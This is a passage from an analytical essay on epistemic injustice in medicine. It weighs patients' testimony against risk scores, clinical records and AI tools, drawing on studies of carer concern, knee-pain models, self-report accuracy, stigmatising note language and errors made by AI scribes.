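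An accurate score can therefore justify giving less weight to a patient's yes/no answer, but not refusing to hear her account, which may reveal why the score is wrong in her case. Hummel's first description, in which patients have nothing relevant to add, seems to fit only the narrow question of who is likely to become addicted. A good formula may well predict that better than patients themselves can, and Hummel too expects AI to earn authority only on narrow, well-validated tasks. Even if a flag is correct, clinicians still have to find out how much pain the patient is in and decide what to do about it.

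Hummel adds that people can also receive too much credit. If doctors' hunches about addiction are worse than a validated score, patients do worse when doctors follow their hunches. A low score might even help a patient whose doctor distrusts her for no good reason.

### Building a problem and solving it

Hummel's most useful proposal is to judge how people define a medical problem separately from how well a tool solves it. Defining a problem means deciding what matters, what counts as a disease and which outcome to aim for. Solving it means getting accurate answers and better care once those decisions are made. Patients' knowledge may be indispensable for defining a problem but unnecessary for solving it. In the type 1 diabetes trial, patients should have had a say in which harms to risk, but nobody needed their help to read a retinal scan.

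NarxCare also seems to have been built around the wrong goal. Pozzi reports Oliva's argument that these systems aim to reduce opioid prescriptions and count as effective if prescriptions fall, even if patients' pain or quality of life gets worse. Hummel describes the same danger, in which a monitoring programme happens to cut prescribing and cutting prescriptions then becomes the goal. People in chronic pain would probably have chosen a different goal. Hummel suggests asking whether those affected can still contest and revise how the problem has been defined. With NarxCare, they probably can't do so easily, because the formula is secret and doctors take a risk if they ignore it.

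Researchers can't measure a score's accuracy until someone has chosen the outcome it should predict, so high accuracy can't show that they chose the right one. A score could predict overdoses very well and still be a poor guide to whose pain to treat.

Herzog and Branford (2025), in *Relational Ethics and Structural Epistemic Injustice of AI in Medicine*, are mainly concerned with how AI tools are designed. They argue that decision-support tools risk excluding patients and medical staff from the processes through which medicine learns about matters such as people's everyday lives, their values, their ideas of good health and how they live with a disease. They see the tools as channels through which patients, clinicians and researchers share knowledge. A tool designed without patients will convey little of what patients know, even if each doctor listens politely. Herzog and Branford therefore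 want designers to aim from the start to include patients' and clinicians' knowledge.

Herzog, in *Inexplicable AI in Medicine as a Form of Epistemic Oppression*, makes the related argument that tools nobody can explain exclude important people from producing knowledge. The argument applies to Kathryn's doctors as well as to Kathryn, since none of them could learn anything from a number alone.

Herzog and Branford also dispute that doctors will soon have a duty to use AI as the state of the art. Herzog writes in *Contested epistemic obligations of technologically mediated medical decision making* that most claims of such a duty rest on signs that AI can reduce diagnostic errors and improve health outcomes. Those seem like strong reasons where everyone agrees on what a better outcome would be, as with avoiding a missed cancer, but weaker ones where people disagree, as with opioid prescribing.

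The remedy need not be to use less AI. Developers built the knee-pain model around patients' reports, and Hummel thinks AI could support testimony that doctors would otherwise doubt.

Pozzi and Santoni de Sio (2026), in *Epistemic Justice as a Condition for Meaningful Human Control Over Medical AI*, go further, arguing that epistemic justice helps make meaningful human control of medical AI possible, and that achieving either requires addressing inequalities of power in how people develop and use these systems. Hummel doubts that control and justice are so closely linked, because a system under human control responds to human reasons, and justice is only one of these, alongside benefit to the patient, avoiding harm and respect for the patient's choices. People in full control of a tool could therefore, in principle, accept some epistemic injustice for the sake of something weightier. Hummel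 offers no actual case from medical AI in which they should.

### Whether the concept helps doctors

Psychiatrists have argued about epistemic injustice more sharply than most, because mental illness sometimes affects what patients believe. Crichton, Carel and Kidd (2017), in *Epistemic injustice in psychiatry*, claim that people with mental disorders are even more vulnerable to this injustice than people with bodily illnesses. In one of their cases, a former nun was burning incense to ward off demons. Doctors admitted her against her will as psychotic, but later concluded that she was acting on her religious beliefs.

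In *What does epistemic injustice add?* (2023), the psychiatrists Brent Kious and Benjamin Lewis and the bioethicist Scott Kim replied that a few cases don't show what psychiatrists usually do. They also think the concept of epistemic injustice adds little, since ordinary standards of good practice already required the nun's doctors to distinguish unusual religious beliefs from psychosis. They separate psychiatric diagnosis from race because a person's race has no bearing on how much they know, but a diagnosis sometimes does. (A risk score, if accurate, may likewise be a fair reason for doubt.) Finally, they fear that talk of injustice will pressure doctors into deferring to patients. For example, they think doctors have a duty to doubt a depressed man in an emergency department who denies having attempted suicide but has a nearly toxic level of a painkiller in his blood and marks around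 his neck.

Aftab (2023), in *Epistemic justice is an essential component of good psychiatric care*, replies that nobody prominent in the debate asks doctors to believe everything patients say. Doctors should give beliefs the credence they merit, and they commit an injustice when they lower their usual standards of fairness for a marginalised group. Aftab's example is a patient with a psychiatric diagnosis who reports a serious physical symptom, which doctors attribute to anxiety without investigating. Kious and colleagues agree that this is wrong and even that it is epistemic injustice, but they think "bad clinical reasoning" describes it well enough.

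That name may be good enough for a single case, but it doesn't prompt anyone to look for a pattern. If doctors' mistakes about psychiatric patients mostly run in the same direction, a hospital that treats each one as a separate lapse may never notice. Aftab also suggests the slogan "believe patients" to correct a known tendency to disbelieve them. Kious and colleagues reject the slogan as special deference. But a doctor who has learned that she underrates certain patients should adjust upwards, as she would for a thermometer that reads low, and that isn't deference. She needs to know how far she underrates them, though, and neither side has a figure.

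*Agential Epistemic Injustice in Clinical Interactions Is Bad for Medicine* (Bortolotti, 2025) studies the problem through video recordings of young people in British emergency mental health services. University counsellors had sent a student, Robert, who said he was miserable and suicidal. The practitioner pointed out that his expression varied somewhat and that he sometimes smiled, and later established that he wouldn't have ended his life that night. Robert left with advice to visit a self-help website and keep seeing his counsellors. A young woman, Gemma, said she felt unable to eat and that it was out of control. The practitioner asked whether she was trying to eat whatever she fancied.

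Within three months, Robert had returned to the emergency department twice, once after an overdose, and Gemma had lost enough weight to qualify for a diagnosis of anorexia. Bortolotti accepts that better conversations might not have prevented either outcome, and that two examples can't show how common conversations like theirs are.

Bortolotti holds that clinicians should explore what a patient says before challenging it, especially when it concerns the patient's own feelings, on which people usually have the most authority. Clinicians are free to disagree afterwards. This answers the worry that they will believe patients too readily fairly well, because the doctors of the man with marks on his neck could ask him about them and still not believe him. Bortolotti also has a clinical argument besides the moral one, which is that patients whom doctors challenge too early may hold back information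 and may not return in the next crisis.

The same standard could apply to risk scores. A doctor who sees a high score would tell the patient and ask what might explain it before deciding anything. In Kathryn's case, that question might have brought up the pets. The clinician who kept the database report secret would fail the standard even if his suspicions were correct.

### Chronic fatigue syndrome and the limits of proof

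Chronic fatigue syndrome is a hard case for both sides. It causes disabling exhaustion that rest doesn't relieve and exertion makes worse. *Striking the balance with epistemic injustice in healthcare* (Byrne, 2020) describes it as a condition with no agreed cause or reliable test that may turn out to be several illnesses. In the 1980s, some people dismissed it as "yuppie flu".

Charlotte Blease, Havi Carel and Keith Geraghty argue that patients with chronic fatigue syndrome suffer both of the injustices Fricker describes. They say that doctors who are uncertain about the condition come to doubt the people who have it, and that medical schools don't teach the concepts that would help. They cite trainee doctors who regarded the condition as mere tiredness, and GPs who were reluctant to diagnose it or refer patients. One GP spoke of "a certain personality trait that is chronic fatigue waiting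 to happen".

Byrne agrees that these patients face negative stereotypes but thinks Blease and colleagues read some of the GPs too harshly. Diagnosis is slow partly because doctors must first rule out everything else. One GP worried that the label could become a self-fulfilling prophecy, which may reflect a reasonable belief that diagnoses change how people live with their symptoms. The same GP said a second opinion from a good colleague would make them more confident in the diagnosis. Another saw no point in referrals because the specialist clinic had nothing to offer. Byrne argues that critics who take all this as prejudice without checking are stereotyping doctors.

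We can't tell from a few lines of an interview which reading is right. A doctor can think chronic fatigue syndrome is a poor category and still fully believe that the patient in front of her can't get through a day's work. The remark about personality is harder to defend because it is a judgement about the patient. A decision-support tool trained on GPs' diagnoses would not preserve these differences. If a doctor withheld the diagnosis, for a good reason or a bad one, the label would record only that the patient didn't have the illness.

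Conditions like this also complicate Hummel's demand for evidence, as Hummel acknowledges. Fibromyalgia, which causes widespread pain, is defined partly by patients' continued suffering while standard tests find nothing. A doctor who insists on an abnormal test result before believing such a patient will never believe her. Researchers who accept only familiar kinds of proof could also miss epistemic injustice because the people who suffer it can't supply such proof. Hummel therefore allows that demanding evidence of injustice can itself be unjust if what counts as evidence is defined too rigidly.

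Hummel proposes widening what counts as evidence, since doing without evidence altogether is impossible. For example, a doctor might accept a fibromyalgia patient's carefully kept symptom diary as evidence even though her scans come back normal.

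## Do patients' accounts add information to clinical data?

A fibromyalgia patient's symptom diary helps her doctor only if it contains something that her scans and notes don't. An account can be true and add nothing, as when a man whose thermometer reads 39°C says he feels feverish. Patients' accounts add information if someone who already has the clinical data makes better estimates after hearing them. Humanities scholars expect that they do, and defenders of evidence hierarchies have reasons to doubt it, but researchers can settle this part of the disagreement by measuring whether the estimates improve.

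### "Are you worried your child is getting worse?"

Since 2020, staff at Monash Health, a hospital network in Melbourne, have asked parents and other carers whether they are worried that their child is getting worse before taking each set of vital signs after triage. *When a parent is worried that their child is getting worse, listen!* (Mills, Lin and colleagues, 2025) explains that the hospital introduced the question after several critical incidents, and that families helped design the scheme. Carers answer yes or no rather than telling a story. If a carer says yes, staff ask scripted follow-up questions to check that the worry is about the child's condition, then follow the usual procedure for a patient who may be deteriorating.

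Over 26 months, Mills and colleagues collected 189,708 answers about 24,239 children. Of the children whose carers said yes at least once, 6.9% went to intensive care, compared with 1.8% of the others. That gives an odds ratio of about 4:

0.069 / 0.931 = 0.074

0.018 / 0.982 = 0.018

0.074 / 0.018 ≈ 4

In Monash University's *Research finds a parent's intuition for their child's health is hard to beat*, Mills says that a child with a worried parent was "around four times more likely to require intensive care". That is a fair description, but 93 of every 100 children with a worried carer did not go to intensive care, and many children who did had carers who never said they were worried. By a rough calculation from the percentages, there were about 350 of these children, compared with about 325 whose carers were worried, because the group without worried carers was four times as large. The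 worried carers weren't necessarily wrong, since a child can get worse and then recover on an ordinary ward.

A visibly ill child will tend to have both a worried mother and a racing heart, so the ratio of 4 doesn't measure how much the carers added to the clinical data. *Are You Worried Your Child Is Getting Worse?*, a review on the children's medicine website Don't Forget the Bubbles, gives the adjusted figure. Among children who were alike in age, triage category, vital signs and various social factors, the odds of intensive care were 1.72 times as high if the carer was worried (95% confidence interval 1.40 to 2.11). If a child's other characteristics suggested a 3% chance of intensive care, the carer's worry would raise it to about 5%. Carers therefore add a modest amount of information.

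Single vital signs added less than carers' concern. HealthDay's *Caregiver concern can be key to identifying critical illness in hospitalized children* (2025) gives adjusted odds ratios from 1.12 for an abnormal heart rate to 1.26 for an abnormal breathing rate. This comparison probably overstates the carers' advantage. A child with pneumonia may have a fast pulse, fast breathing and low oxygen all at once, and a regression divides their shared effect among them, so each looks weak. A fairer comparison would set the carer's answer against all the vital signs together. But the triage nurse may already have taken the carer's worry into account when choosing a category, in which case adjusting for triage hides some of what the carer contributed.

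Mills and colleagues also report that carers' concern came before any abnormal vital sign in about 19% of cases, by a median of more than seven hours. According to Monash Health's *Trust the parents*, that figure covers only the 1,898 cases with both a recorded concern and abnormal vital signs, not every case with a worried carer. The 19% therefore amounts to about 360 children.

These results have several limitations. Only a third of the 73,845 eligible visits had a recorded answer, and staff may have been more likely to ask, or to record the answer, when a child looked ill. The researchers did not adjust for long-term illness, which could make parents more anxious and intensive care more likely. The average child had nearly eight recorded answers, but a sicker child who stays longer will have more, giving their carer more chances to say yes. Don't Forget the Bubbles takes the low share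 of yes answers (4.7%) as a sign that families are selective, but nearly one carer in five said yes at some point.

A carer's yes could also have caused some of the admissions it predicted. It was supposed to bring a doctor to the bedside, and that doctor may have sent some children to intensive care who would otherwise have stayed on the ward. This is unlikely to explain the whole link between worry and admission, because worried carers' children were also more likely to need a ventilator (adjusted odds ratio 1.85), and few doctors would ventilate a child to reassure a parent. Prompt treatment may also have kept some children out of intensive care, which would make the carers look less accurate than they were. Too few children died to settle the question. The adjusted odds ratio for death was 1.02, with a confidence interval of 0.18 to 5.81.

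Deaths are more informative in older patients. *Patient or caregiver concerns for clinical deterioration are associated with critical illness* (Park, Crabtree and colleagues, 2026) covers 32,962 emergency visits by people aged 65 and over in the same hospital network, where staff asked patients or their carers a similar question. Concern was associated with adjusted odds ratios of 1.21 for intensive care and 1.44 for death. A doctor may send a patient to intensive care because the patient is worried, but that response is unlikely to cause a death, so it is a less likely explanation for the link with death. The link could still reflect things the doctors already knew, since it is unclear from the abstract whether the analysis adjusted for vital signs.

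Park and colleagues' analysis is close to a prediction model with a patient-reported item, but they do not report whether the item made predictions more accurate. Improved accuracy is a stricter test than an odds ratio. An item with an odds ratio of 1.2 moves a 10% risk to about 12%, which will rarely change what clinicians do. Mills and colleagues list the effect of adding carers' concern to early warning systems as a subject for future research.

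### Using patients' pain as the label

The model trained to predict knee pain from X-rays used patients' answers about their pain as its label instead of as an input. Radiologists use the Kellgren–Lawrence scale to grade osteoarthritis damage on an X-ray from 0 to 4, but the grade is a poor guide to how much a knee hurts. Black Americans report worse knee pain than white Americans with the same grade, and researchers had mostly attributed the difference to causes outside the knee, such as stress.

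In 2021, a team from Stanford, Harvard and other American institutions tested that explanation on 4,172 people who had knee osteoarthritis or a high risk of it. The patients had filled in a questionnaire about knee pain, scored from 0 (worst) to 100 (no pain). The team trained a neural network to predict this score from the X-ray alone, then tested it on 1,295 patients not included in the training data.

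In the test group, Black patients' scores were on average 10.6 points worse than other patients' scores. To find out how much of this gap the state of the knee could account for, the team fitted a regression:

pain score = a + b × (patient is Black) + c × (severity of the knee)

Here b is the gap that remains between patients whose knees are equally bad. When the team measured severity by the radiologists' grade, b was 9.7 points, so the grade accounted for 9% of the original gap. When they used the network's prediction instead, b fell to 6.1 points, so the prediction accounted for 43%.

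Both measures came from the same X-rays, and the choice of label explains much of the difference. If the team had trained the network to reproduce radiologists' grades, it would have learned to disregard anything the grade leaves out, however many X-rays they gave it. Because they trained it on pain instead, it could pick up any feature that tends to go with pain, including features nobody had thought to grade. Doctors developed the scale decades ago in white British populations, so it may well miss things that matter in other groups. The diversity of the patients in the training data also mattered. A network trained without any Black patients accounted for 2.3 times as much of the racial gap as the grade did, compared with an average of 4.9 times for networks trained on equally large but diverse groups.

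If the result is right, much of the pain that researchers had attributed to stress had a physical cause in the knee, and patients' reports were a better guide to it than the grade. The X-rays contained this information, but researchers needed patients' answers to find it.

Clinics would still need to ask patients about their pain, because a patient is a far better source than an X-ray on how much a particular knee hurts. The network's predictions explained only 16% of the variation in pain scores, compared with 10% for the grade. A model can account for much of the difference between two groups' averages and still predict badly for individuals, because individual differences largely cancel out in an average.

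Later work has confirmed that X-rays contain some information about pain, but not much. Hill, Byrum and colleagues (2023), in *An Algorithmic Approach to Understanding Osteoarthritic Knee Pain*, trained networks on the same collection of X-rays and explained 14% of the variation in pain. They report that one network was 96% accurate at identifying severe pain. But it found only 4 of the 472 severely painful knees, and a rule that called no knee severely painful would have been right slightly more often. (A lower cut-off would have found more of them.)

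The 2021 team could not say which features of the knee their network relied on. This became more worrying when Hill, Koback and Schilling (2024) used the same X-rays to show how easily networks find shortcuts, which are patterns in the data that help prediction but have no medical meaning. Dartmouth Health's *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer* describes networks that "predicted" whether patients avoided beer or refried beans, apparently by detecting things like differences in clinics' X-ray equipment. If clinics differ in their equipment and also in their patients' race and pain, a network could account for part of the racial gap by recognising the clinic.

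The 2021 team had checked for this problem. Within each racial group, their network still predicted pain better than the grade did, and they found no sign that it depended on a feature particular to one site. But the Dartmouth researchers found that a network stopped from using one shortcut tended to use another, so these checks are only partly reassuring.

Data from other hospitals would be a better test. Chavoshi, Dapamede and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Pre-trained Medical Image Embeddings for Knee Pain Score Prediction*, used X-rays to predict the pain ratings of 17,157 patients at Emory University, with an average error of about 2 points on a scale of 0 to 10. Alkhatatbeh, Alkhatatbeh and colleagues (2026), in *Racial disparities in pain and total knee arthroplasty across knee osteoarthritis phenotypes*, sorted 20,030 Emory patients into three groups. In the group whose pain was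 much worse than their X-rays suggested, 54% were Black, compared with 29% in the group with the most damaged knees. So the unexplained racial disparity in pain also appears outside the original dataset, but neither Emory study tested whether a network trained on pain would help to explain it, and the 43% still comes from a single dataset.

### One question about overall health

The most heavily studied patient report, which may also be the shortest, is a person's rating of their own general health. Researchers ask people for this rating, usually on a scale of four or five words, and then track deaths among them.

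Mutz and Lewis (2022), in *Cross-classification between self-rated health and health status*, did this with 373,761 members of UK Biobank, a health study of British volunteers. They also grouped people by whether a life insurer would probably accept their medical history on standard terms. Over about 12 years, 21,980 participants died. The table gives each group's death rate as a multiple of the rate among people with a favourable history and excellent self-rated health, adjusted for income, education, smoking and similar factors.

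| Medical history | Excellent | Good | Fair | Poor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable | 1.00 | 1.16 | 1.59 | 2.17 |
| Unfavourable | 1.37 | 1.73 | 2.72 | 5.24 |

People with a favourable medical history who called their health poor died at a higher rate than people with an unfavourable history who called theirs excellent or good. The rating also made more difference among people with an unfavourable history. In that group, the death rate for "poor" was 3.8 times the rate for "excellent" (5.24 / 1.37), compared with 2.2 times among people with a favourable history. We would expect this if a record of heart disease covers both people who barely notice it and people who can't get up the stairs, and patients know which group they are in.

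However, the medical history was a crude yes-or-no measure, based on illnesses that participants reported themselves and a nurse confirmed in an interview. So Mutz and Lewis mostly compared two kinds of self-report. UK Biobank's members are also unusual, since only about 5% of the people invited took part.

Other researchers have compared self-rated health with clinical measurements. In *Health Risk or Resource?*, Bopp, Braun and colleagues (2012) followed 8,251 Swiss adults and found that self-rated health was still linked to death over 30 years after they adjusted for factors that included blood pressure, blood glucose and medication. Mutz and Lewis describe a Brazilian study of 1,322 older people in which the rating predicted ten-year mortality about as well as a score built from clinical measures, and still predicted it after adjustment for that score.

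Asking a few more questions predicts death better than asking one. In *5 year mortality predictors in 498,103 UK Biobank participants*, Ganna and Ingelsson used 13 questions for men and 11 for women to score the risk of dying within five years. The score had a c statistic, a measure of how well it ranks people by risk, of 0.80 for men and 0.79 for women. It significantly outperformed the Charlson index, a standard score based on diagnosed diseases. The strongest single predictor was self-reported health for men and a previous cancer diagnosis for women. Among people with no major disease, smoking was a better predictor than either.

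The association between self-rated health and mortality isn't always robust. In a study of older adults in Spain, *Self-reported health status and mortality from all-causes of death*, those who rated their health as poor had a death rate 1.73 times as high over six years. After adjustment for weight, smoking, diet and other factors, the ratio fell to 1.34, and chance could explain the remaining difference. At 12 years the adjusted ratio was 1.53, which chance was unlikely to explain.

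A patient's single rating of their own health is useful for predicting what will happen to them. A doctor can learn almost nothing from it about what is wrong, because a failing heart, a bad back or a miserable winter can each lead a person to rate their health as poor.

### What people get wrong about themselves

People are less reliable when they report what they do. In *Metered-Dose Inhaler Adherence in a Clinical Trial*, Cynthia Rand and colleagues (1992) fitted inhalers with a device that recorded the time of every puff. Although 73% of participants said they used the inhaler three times a day on average, the device showed that only 15% used it at least 2.5 times a day. Another 14% had fired it more than 100 times within three hours, presumably to empty it before a clinic visit. Weighing the canisters, a seemingly objective check, also overestimated use.

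People's reports of what they eat are no more reliable. Researchers can check them with doubly labelled water, which contains rare forms of hydrogen and oxygen. The speed at which these leave the body shows how much energy a person burns, which is about how much they eat if their weight is steady. Steven Lichtman and colleagues (1992) used this method with ten obese people who couldn't lose weight on what they reported as a very low-calorie diet. They were eating about twice what they reported, and they overstated their physical activity by about half. These ten were an extreme group, but Amy Subar and colleagues (2003) found the same tendency in 484 American adults. On a questionnaire about how often they ate various foods, both men and women understated their energy intake by roughly a third.

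People misjudge their sleep partly because they aren't awake to observe it. Diane Lauderdale and colleagues (2008) had 669 middle-aged people wear motion sensors on their wrists. The sensors recorded about six hours of sleep a night, while participants reported nearly seven, and the correlation between the two was below 0.5. The shortest sleepers overstated their sleep the most. Wrist sensors can record lying still as sleep, but that error would make measured sleep too long and the real gap wider.

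Errors in patients' reports vary from person to person, and sometimes with the illness in question, so a tool's builders can't correct them by subtracting a fixed amount, such as 45 minutes from everyone's reported sleep. Heavier people, for example, tend to understate their food intake more, so a tool that relied on reported diet to predict diabetes would be most wrong about the people at highest risk.

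The medical record often doesn't show what patients do outside the clinic. It can show that a doctor prescribed an inhaler, but not that the patient used it, and any information it has about diet or sleep almost certainly came from the patient. A designer who wants to know whether patients take their medicine should look for a pharmacy record or an electronic monitor, and treat a patient's "yes, every day" as weak evidence.

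None of this shows that people misreport pain or fatigue to the same degree. No device can measure fatigue, so we know much less about how large the errors in those reports are.

### Whether a story adds more than a yes

The Melbourne carers answered yes or no, the knee patients filled in a questionnaire, the Biobank volunteers chose one of four words, and the cancer symptom trials also used structured answers. None of these studies compared patients' free accounts with their structured answers on the same outcome, and such comparisons seem to be rare. So the good results for self-report are not evidence either way on whether narratives add anything further.

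The diet research offers weak evidence that people report more accurately in a narrative format than on a questionnaire. Subar and colleagues also had interviewers ask people to go through everything they had eaten the day before, which is closer to telling a story than ticking boxes is. People understated their energy intake by 12% to 20% with this method, about half as much as on the questionnaire. But yesterday is also much easier to remember than a typical month, so the format may explain little of the difference.

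The staff in Melbourne probably did hear carers' stories. When a carer said yes, the follow-up questions must often have brought out a reason, and a nurse may have acted on it, but the analysis included only the yes. If nurses also recorded the reason, researchers could check whether it improved predictions among children whose carers had all said yes.

Knowing the reason for a parent's worry might not always help. Monash Health describes a mother who brought her premature baby to the emergency department with a runny nose and reduced feeds because she had a "bad feeling". The baby soon went into respiratory failure, and recovered after extensive resuscitation. The mother could hardly have said more than that something was wrong, so answering "yes" when asked if she was worried would have conveyed nearly all of it.

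## What clinical hierarchies and records leave out

The Melbourne carers' worry could improve predictions because staff asked about it and recorded the answer. Most of what patients know reaches the record only if it comes up in an ordinary consultation and is then included in a note, which the doctor may write hours later. Researchers have measured how much is lost in this process.

### The opening minute

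The 1984 finding that doctors first interrupted patients after 18 seconds is still widely quoted, and later studies have found similarly early interruptions. *Soliciting the Patient's Agenda* (Marvel et al., 1999) studied 264 recorded visits to North American family doctors. Patients finished their opening statement in 28% of the visits, and doctors who redirected the patient did so after 23 seconds on average. *Eliciting the Patient's Agenda* (Singh Ospina et al., 2019) analysed 112 American consultations. Doctors asked what the patient wanted to discuss in only 40 of them, and interrupted 27 of those 40 patients, after a median of 11 seconds.

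The drop from 23 seconds to 11 in how long patients speak before a doctor interrupts probably isn't a trend. The first figure is a mean and the second a median. The second also comes from recordings that Singh Ospina and colleagues took from trials of decision aids, where doctor and patient may already have known what the visit was about.

Some interruptions are also harmless, such as "Which knee?" A concern that surfaces only as the patient is about to leave is a better sign of lost information. Marvel and colleagues found such late concerns in 35% of visits where the doctor hadn't asked what the patient wanted to discuss, and in 15% of visits where the doctor had. Patients who finished their opening statement took only about six seconds longer than those who didn't. Wolf Langewitz and colleagues (2002) asked doctors in a Swiss outpatient clinic to keep quiet until the patient had finished.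 The 335 patients talked for 92 seconds on average, and only seven talked for more than five minutes.

Ninety-two seconds is a much larger share of a visit in some health systems than in others. Visits to the children's specialty clinic described in *Review of interruptions in a pediatric subspecialty outpatient clinic* averaged 26 minutes, 12 of them spent on the history. The 510 South Korean consultations in *Consultation time and communication patterns in outpatient care* averaged just over five minutes.

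The wording of a doctor's question can matter as much as the length of the visit. John Heritage and colleagues (2007) had American family doctors ask some patients "Is there something else you want to address in the visit today?" and others the same question with "anything" instead of "something". Among patients with more than one problem, the "something" version reduced the number of concerns left undiscussed by 78%. The "anything" version made no clear difference, perhaps because it sounds as though the doctor expects a no.

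A clinician can turn the conversation away from a patient's experience without interrupting, so timing interruptions would miss it. *What to take up from the patient's talk?*, a study of first psychiatric interviews, describes clinicians who let patients finish talking about an experience, paused, and then asked the next routine question, which usually moved the conversation on to symptoms and facts.

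### What gets written down

In *How Accurate Is the Medical Record?*, Saul Weiner and colleagues (2020) sent actors posing as patients to doctors who had agreed to such visits but didn't know when they would happen. The actors secretly recorded the visits, and the researchers compared 105 recordings with the doctors' notes. The notes left out 455 findings and included 181 that never took place. Nine in ten notes had at least one error.

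With real patients, researchers usually compare the note with a form the patient filled in, which is structured self-report. Sergey Pakhomov and colleagues (2008) did this for 1,119 American patients and three symptoms. For shortness of breath, the form and the note agreed in about 73% of cases. That sounds respectable until one allows for luck, since two people who ticked boxes at random with the same frequencies would agree about half the time. The usual correction is a statistic called kappa:

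kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

For shortness of breath, kappa was (0.73 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50), or 0.46, roughly halfway between chance and perfect agreement. It was 0.52 for chest pain and 0.38 for cough.

Agreement can be much worse when a questionnaire covers more symptoms. At an American eye clinic, Nita Valikodath and colleagues (2017) found that the questionnaire and the note matched exactly for only 38 of 162 patients. When they differed, the patient had usually reported a symptom that the doctor hadn't recorded.

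Not every omission is a mistake. A form may prompt people to tick a cough they would never have mentioned, and a doctor treating a cataract can reasonably ignore some mild redness. In DPC News' *What My AI Scribe Taught Me About Being a Doctor*, a doctor with thirty years in practice makes a similar point about patients' stories: "The note didn't need those stories, but the relationship certainly did." That may be true for a doctor who will see the same patient next month and remember them, but a decision-support tool gets only the note.

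Patients who can read their notes can catch some of these errors. In a survey by Sigall Bell and colleagues (2020), 21% of the 22,889 American respondents who had read their notes had found what they considered a mistake. Of those, 42% thought it was serious. The response rate was low, and people who have found a mistake have more reason to answer a survey about notes.

Many doctors have opposed letting patients read their records. Blease, Salmi and colleagues (2021) write in *Patients, clinicians and open notes* that when the Swedish region of Uppsala gave patients online access, physicians who wanted to stop the project reported it to nine authorities. They argue that doctors who expect the records to confuse patients or make them anxious are often relying on an unfair stereotype, which would be a case of testimonial injustice.

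### Words that signal doubt

A doctor can write down everything a patient says in words that cast doubt on it. Mary Catherine Beach and colleagues read 600 notes from an American clinic for *Testimonial Injustice* (2021) and found three ways in which doctors did this. Doctors put the patient's word in quotation marks, as in *had a "reaction" to the medication*, chose verbs such as "claims" or "insists", or reported symptoms as hearsay.

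The researchers then used software to look for these features in 9,251 notes about 3,374 patients. The odds that a note contained such a quotation were 48% higher for Black patients than for white patients, and the odds of a doubting verb were 25% higher. Notes about Black patients also contained more hearsay. The odds of a quotation were 22% higher in notes about women than in notes about men, but the other two measures didn't differ.

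Michael Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Negative Patient Descriptors*, searched 40,113 notes from a Chicago medical centre for words such as "aggressive", "noncompliant" and "refuses". After adjustment for social background and health, Black patients had 2.54 times the odds of white patients of having at least one negative description in their notes. Gracie Himmelstein and colleagues (2022) found a smaller gap at another American hospital, where 2.5% of admission notes contained stigmatising language and the rate was 0.67 percentage points higher for Black patients than for white patients. The size of the gap seems to depend a good deal on the word list and the hospital.

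These counts don't prove prejudice. Medical students learn to write "patient reports", so the hearsay wording is partly convention, and some patients do refuse treatment. But convention alone should affect all patients' records about equally, and these counts are uneven across patients.

There is better evidence that the wording of medical notes affects care. In *Do Words Matter?*, Anna Goddu and colleagues (2018) randomly gave 413 medical students and trainee doctors one of two notes about a man in severe pain from sickle cell disease, a blood disorder that mostly affects Black people. Both notes contained the same medical facts, but one used neutral language and the other stigmatising language. Those who read the stigmatising note thought worse of the man and chose less aggressive treatment for his pain.

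A model trained on medical records can learn doctors' doubt as if it were a fact about patients. Suppose doctors see 200 people with the same pain. They believe 100 of them and write "reports pain", and they doubt the other 100 and write "claims pain". In each group, 20 people have a disease that shows up only on a scan. The doctors scan 90% of the people they believe and 30% of the people they doubt, and within each group they choose whom to scan without knowing who is ill. They find 18 cases in the first group and 6 in the second, and the other 16 people with the disease are recorded as healthy.

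A model trained on these records will learn that people who "claim" pain are a third as likely to have the disease. It would also pass a test on thousands of new patients from the same hospitals, because the doctors there doubt patients and order scans in the same way. The data would not show that the two groups were equally ill.

Removing explicit mentions of race from clinical notes may not be enough to prevent racial bias. Hammaad Adam and colleagues (2022) found in *Write It Like You See It* that models could still work out a patient's race from notes edited this way, though human experts could not. Models trained on the edited notes could still reproduce existing racial differences in treatment.

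Letting patients read their notes might make doctors more careful about tone, but it might also lead them to omit useful information. Blease and colleagues quote a British GP who feared leaving things out to avoid upsetting patients, including "the mismatch between symptoms and signs". A doctor sometimes has good grounds for doubt, and a colleague needs to know them. The doctor can record those grounds by writing "walked in easily, reports pain of 9 out of 10" instead of "claims pain of 9 out of 10", which conveys doubt without explaining it.

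### What AI scribes keep and drop

An AI scribe is software that listens to a consultation and drafts the clinical note, which the doctor then checks and signs. It should help with some of these losses, because the draft doesn't depend on what the doctor remembers hours later.

Notes seem to be longer when doctors use AI scribes. Wong (2026), in *AI scribe use associated with reduced documentation time but longer clinical notes*, also reports a modest saving of doctors' time. But a longer note isn't necessarily more faithful. Cheng (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI) scribes showed mixed effects on documentation time*, summarises a comparison by Lukac and colleagues of two AI scribes with doctors' usual methods. Burnout improved somewhat with both scribes, but both still produced clinically significant inaccuracies.

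Elham Asgari and colleagues (2025), working with a London company that makes an AI scribe, had clinicians compare 450 AI-drafted notes with the transcripts, sentence by sentence. The clinicians found 191 invented statements and judged that 84 of them could have changed a patient's diagnosis or treatment if left uncorrected. They also found 1,712 omissions, 286 of them that serious. On average, there was roughly one serious invention for every five notes and two serious omissions for every three. Some of the versions tested were deliberately experimental, and the best did much better than the average.

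The total is about four omissions per note, close to Weiner's figure for doctors writing their own notes. The two teams counted differently, so these figures can't show whether doctors or scribes are worse, but they suggest that omission is the more common failure for both.

Hospitals may be looking harder for false statements in AI-drafted notes than for omissions. When Mass General Brigham, a US hospital group, tried an AI scribe on roughly 500 visits, its safety question was whether the system was making things up. A doctor who checks a draft has a decent chance of noticing a false statement because it is on the screen, but to notice that the draft leaves out a long flight the patient took on Monday, the doctor has to remember the flight.

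Some errors involve a decision that changed during the visit. SmarterArticles' *The Third Listener* (2026) describes a preprint by Sebastian Fox and colleagues, who ran 142 consultations through three commercial scribes. In one test scenario, the clinician suggested a thumb splint and then settled on a wrist brace, but the scribe recorded the splint as applied. Slides from the National Academies give a more dangerous example. A doctor and patient had agreed to stop tacrolimus, a drug that suppresses the immune system, because of serious side effects, but the scribe wrote "Continue tacrolimus."

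A full transcript would have shown what happened in both cases, which is the main argument for keeping one. It would also keep the stairs, the cloth and the flight, in the patient's order, for anyone who later had a reason to look. Medical Xpress (2024) reports that one company's software already lets doctors click on any word of a drafted note and hear that part of the visit.

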